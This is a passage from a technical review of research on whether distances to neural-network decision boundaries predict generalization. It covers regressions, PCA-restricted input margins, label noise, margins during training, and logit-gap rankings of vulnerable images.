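The typical error of the full regression was about 4 percentage points for the convolutional networks, whose gaps ranged from 1 to 35 points. It was about 2 points for the residual networks on CIFAR-10, where the range was only 6 to 13.5.

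A regression of this kind tolerates errors that would invalidate a certificate. If every estimate at a layer is k times too large, its logarithm is too large by log k, and the regression's constant term cancels this. Only errors that differ between networks or between images can affect the regression's predictions. For example, cubing every logit gap divides every one-gradient estimate by 3 but would leave those predictions unchanged.

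The test was also easier than predicting the gap of an unfamiliar network. The residual networks include three copies of each configuration, so with a random split, a held-out network almost always has a copy among the networks used for fitting. The regression also requires a pool of similar networks whose test accuracy is already known.

### The same regression on other networks

Mouton repeated the regression on the 550 image classifiers from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. The classifiers were in eight groups, each with its own data set and type of architecture. Some groups were too small to fit a regression that used 20 numbers per network. In one group, only 21 networks were available to fit the regression, and its average R² on the remaining networks was below −2,000.

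With two numbers per layer instead of five, the hidden-layer distances gave an R² between 0.63 and 0.93 in six groups, but only 0.30 and 0.38 in the other two. Mouton suspects that the networks in those two groups differed too little in test accuracy. Input distances alone did much worse, with an R² of 0.79 and 0.86 in two groups, at most 0.51 in the other six, and below zero in three of those six.

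The competition itself set the harder task of ranking the networks in a group without knowing any of their test accuracies. One can rank them by average distance alone. Kendall's rank correlation measures how well such a ranking agrees with the ranking by test accuracy. It is the share of pairs of networks in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

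For hidden-layer distances, the correlation depends heavily on the choice of layer. In one group, it was 0.80 with the first hidden layer and 0.11 with the last. In another, it was 0.58 with the first and 0.83 with the last. One cannot tell in advance from the training data which layer will correlate well.

Dividing by the variance can also mislead. In a separate experiment with MNIST networks of increasing width, Mouton found that the normalized hidden-layer distances fell as the networks became wider and more accurate. The unnormalized distances stayed roughly constant beyond a certain width.

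### Measuring only where the data varies

Input distances need no choice of layer and no normalization, because all the networks in a group share the same input space. They still predict generalization poorly, and Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2024), in *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too*, propose that this is because the nearest boundary point often differs from the image in ways that real images never do. In MNIST, for instance, the border pixels are black in every training image. A network whose output changes when the border turns grey has small margins, but this sensitivity doesn't affect its accuracy on new digits, whose borders are also black.

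Mouton and colleagues therefore measure the distance only along the directions in which the training images vary most. Principal component analysis ranks these directions by variance, and they use a standard rule to decide how many to keep, which ranges from three to eight depending on the data set. The one-gradient estimate is then the logit gap divided by the length of the gradient's projection onto those directions. They repeat this calculation as DeepFool does, but with smaller steps, until the distance settles.

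The table gives Kendall's correlation between the average distance and test accuracy in each group. The ordinary input distances and the hidden-layer distances are each estimated from one gradient.

| Data | Ordinary input distance | Restricted input distance | First hidden layer | All hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
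| CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Mouton and colleagues developed the method on the first four groups only. On the last four, the average correlation was 0.68 for the restricted distance and 0.06 for the ordinary one, so the improvement is not a result of tuning.

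Another experiment supports their explanation. For two of the groups, they measured distances within sets of ten directions, starting with those of highest variance. The correlation gradually fell as variance decreased and eventually became negative.

The method is less reliable for comparing networks of different depths, because on CIFAR-10 the relationship between distance and accuracy differs between networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six. One could also construct a data set in which the feature that separates the classes varies very little, and the method would ignore that feature.

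### Why better distances did not help

The restricted distance is a worse estimate of the margin than the ordinary distance, because restricting the search can only increase the distance to the boundary. On the ellipse network at (1,0), allowing only changes in x raises the distance from 0.816 to 1. An attacker is under no such restriction, so the ordinary distance is the one that matters for tampering, even though the restricted distance best predicts test accuracy here.

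Mouton also tested whether more accurate distances predict better by replacing the one-gradient estimate with the modified DeepFool, which finds actual boundary points. The first test used full steps, and the second used smaller steps, which find closer points.

| Method | Average correlation, input | Average correlation, first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| One-gradient estimate | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool, full steps | 0.26 | 0.53 |
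| DeepFool, smaller steps | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The closest boundary points at the input gave the worst predictions of test accuracy. Measurement error therefore isn't the main reason input distances predict poorly, and a high correlation with test accuracy isn't evidence that the distances are accurate.

### Wrong labels and images of noise

An average over the training images can hide large differences between them. Theunissen and colleagues studied this by damaging part of the training data. For MNIST, they trained networks with one hidden layer on three versions of the data: clean, with wrong labels on 20% of the images, and with random noise in place of 20% of the images. They trained 99 networks, using 11 widths and three random starts for each version, and measured distances for 10,000 training images per network by numerical optimization. They did the same for convolutional networks on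 CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data damaged.

In every version, the average margin and accuracy on new data both rose with network width. Within a single network, though, both kinds of damaged image had smaller margins than the clean ones. Wrong labels also reduced the margins of nearby correctly labelled images, while the noise images had much less effect on their neighbours.

If a network fits its training data, the distance from an image to the nearest training image with a different label is an upper bound on the margin. Changing a label at random often puts two differently labelled images close together, which lowers this bound. But in the widest MNIST network trained with wrong labels, Mouton found that the bound accounted for only 17% of the variance in the measured margins, and most margins were far below it.

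The noise images in MNIST are at least 10 units from any training image with a different label, so their margins could be large. Theunissen and colleagues speculate that nothing in training pushes the network to enlarge them once it has memorized the images.

Average margin is a fair way to compare networks only if their training sets contain similar shares of noise images. On MNIST, the noise images hardly affected accuracy on new data, but their small margins lowered the average, which made the network look worse than it was.

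### Distances over the course of training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, followed individual networks through training. After each pass through the data, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. They report results for a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST and a fully connected one on MNIST. (The paper also mentions CIFAR-10, but leaves those results to a later version.)

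The average distance to the decision boundary jumped after the first pass and then declined, even late in training when accuracy had almost stopped changing. It was about the same for training and test images. Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that minimizing the loss moves the boundary towards the misclassified ones to correct them.

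Replacing half of each training batch with adversarial examples made the decline on Fashion-MNIST much smaller. On MNIST, the average distance rose slightly, and in the 2-norm it was nearly twice the distance under ordinary training.

Distance and accuracy thus moved in opposite directions during ordinary training, but in Theunissen and colleagues' experiments both rose as networks became wider. The sign of the correlation depends on which factor varies, so a relationship found in one set of networks may not hold in another.

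The decline is also less certain than it looks in the graphs, because DeepFool gives upper bounds on the margin. If the margin after the first pass was far below the DeepFool distance, part of the later drop could come from a change in DeepFool's error. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking their results with stronger attacks and proven lower bounds.

### Ranking images by their logit gap

Margins can also rank the inputs to a single network. The ranking score that needs the least compute is the logit gap, the difference between the network's two highest logits, which takes one run and no gradient. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if its logit gap ranks all inputs in the same order as their margins do.

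The ellipse network is not margin-consistent, because a point with a larger absolute score can be closer to the boundary. The absolute score is 0.75 at (1, 0), where the margin is 0.816, and about 0.80 at (0, 0.45), where the margin is 0.55.

Ngnawé and colleagues prove that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for detecting vulnerable inputs from the logit gap. If the gap and the margin rank inputs in the same order, then for every radius some threshold on the gap separates the inputs whose margins are within that radius from the rest. If the rankings disagree on two inputs, then at any radius between their margins, only the input with the smaller margin is vulnerable. That input has the larger gap, so any threshold that flags it also flags the other.

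They measured how close real networks come to this, using Kendall's correlation between logit gaps and the distances to the boundary found by the FAB attack. All the networks had undergone some form of robust training. In ordinary networks, almost every image is close to the boundary, so there is little to detect. The last column gives the share of robust images that a threshold wrongly flags when set to catch 95% of the vulnerable ones.

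| Networks | Norm and radius | Correlation | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 17 networks | max, 8/255 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10, two exceptions | max, 8/255 | 0.28 and 0.43 | 83% for both |
| CIFAR-100, 13 networks | max, 8/255 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | 2-norm, 0.5 | 0.66 to 0.80 | 6% to 22% |
| ImageNet, 5 networks | max, 4/255 | 0.63 to 0.78 | 25% to 36% |

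A correlation of 0.85 means that about 92% of pairs are in the right order, while 0.28 means 64%. Robust accuracy does not explain the difference, because one of the two exceptions was among the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the test, classifying 63.9% of images correctly under attack.

Both exceptions come from methods that train directly for a larger input margin. Such training might move the boundary away from an image without raising the logit gap in proportion, though this is a guess. The logit gap still carries some information in these two networks, where its correlations with the FAB distance are 0.28 and 0.43. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network, using 5,000 training images, to predict that distance from the activations of the last hidden layer. Its predictions raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62, so the activations contain information about the margin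 that the logit gap does not.

The last layer is linear, so the distance to the boundary among its inputs is the gap divided by the length of the difference between two classes' weight vectors. In these networks that length is similar for all pairs of classes, so the gap is nearly proportional to the hidden-layer margin. Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesize that the earlier layers preserve distances towards the boundary, up to a common factor, and their measurements are consistent with this. If the hypothesis holds, the gap is also nearly proportional to the input margin. A small Lipschitz constant would not be enough to ensure this, because it limits how large the gap can be for a given margin but not how small.

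### From a ranking to a radius

Even a perfect ranking doesn't give the margin of any image. To catch 95% of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 8/255, the threshold on the logit gap had to be 1.2 for one network and 11 for another. Finding the threshold requires attacking a sample of images for each network. For strongly consistent networks, though, attacking just 500 images was enough to estimate robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images with a small error.

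The thresholds depend on FAB distances, which are upper bounds on the true margins, so some of the images counted as robust may be vulnerable. Ngnawé and colleagues compared the robust accuracy implied by these distances with AutoAttack's and found an average difference of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. This is reassuring, but AutoAttack can also miss vulnerable images, and it includes a version of FAB. Random errors in the FAB distances would make the correlation look weaker than it is, while errors that grow with the logit gap could make it look stronger.

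The thresholds may also fail on inputs designed to defeat them. FAB looks for points right next to the boundary, so the adversarial examples it found had very small logit gaps, and the thresholds would flag them too. An attacker could instead look for an image that the network misclassifies with a large gap. Ngnawé and colleagues leave such attacks to future work and state that their method gives no certificates.

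*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) bases a guaranteed radius on the gap divided by a local Lipschitz constant, as in the slope bounds above. It also trains networks to keep their output probabilities steady under random changes to the image, and proves that this training loss limits the average change in the probabilities. A small average change does not limit the Lipschitz constant, though, because the slope can still be steep in a few directions.

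For perturbations not optimized against the network, the gap alone may be nearly sufficient. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measured how far perturbing images moved the logits of 84 trained convolutional networks and transformers. In the convolutional networks, the movement was almost unrelated to the gap, and the images whose labels flipped were mostly those with small gaps. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement separated correct labels from incorrect ones barely better than chance.

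The same paper uses held-out data to set a rule for approving images, with a limit on the probability that an image is approved and its label then flips. With the limit at 5%, the rule approved 23.2% of images, and 0.02% of all images were approved and then flipped. Like the average guarantees for randomized smoothing, this guarantee covers a population of images and gives no distance within which a particular image's label is guaranteed not to change.
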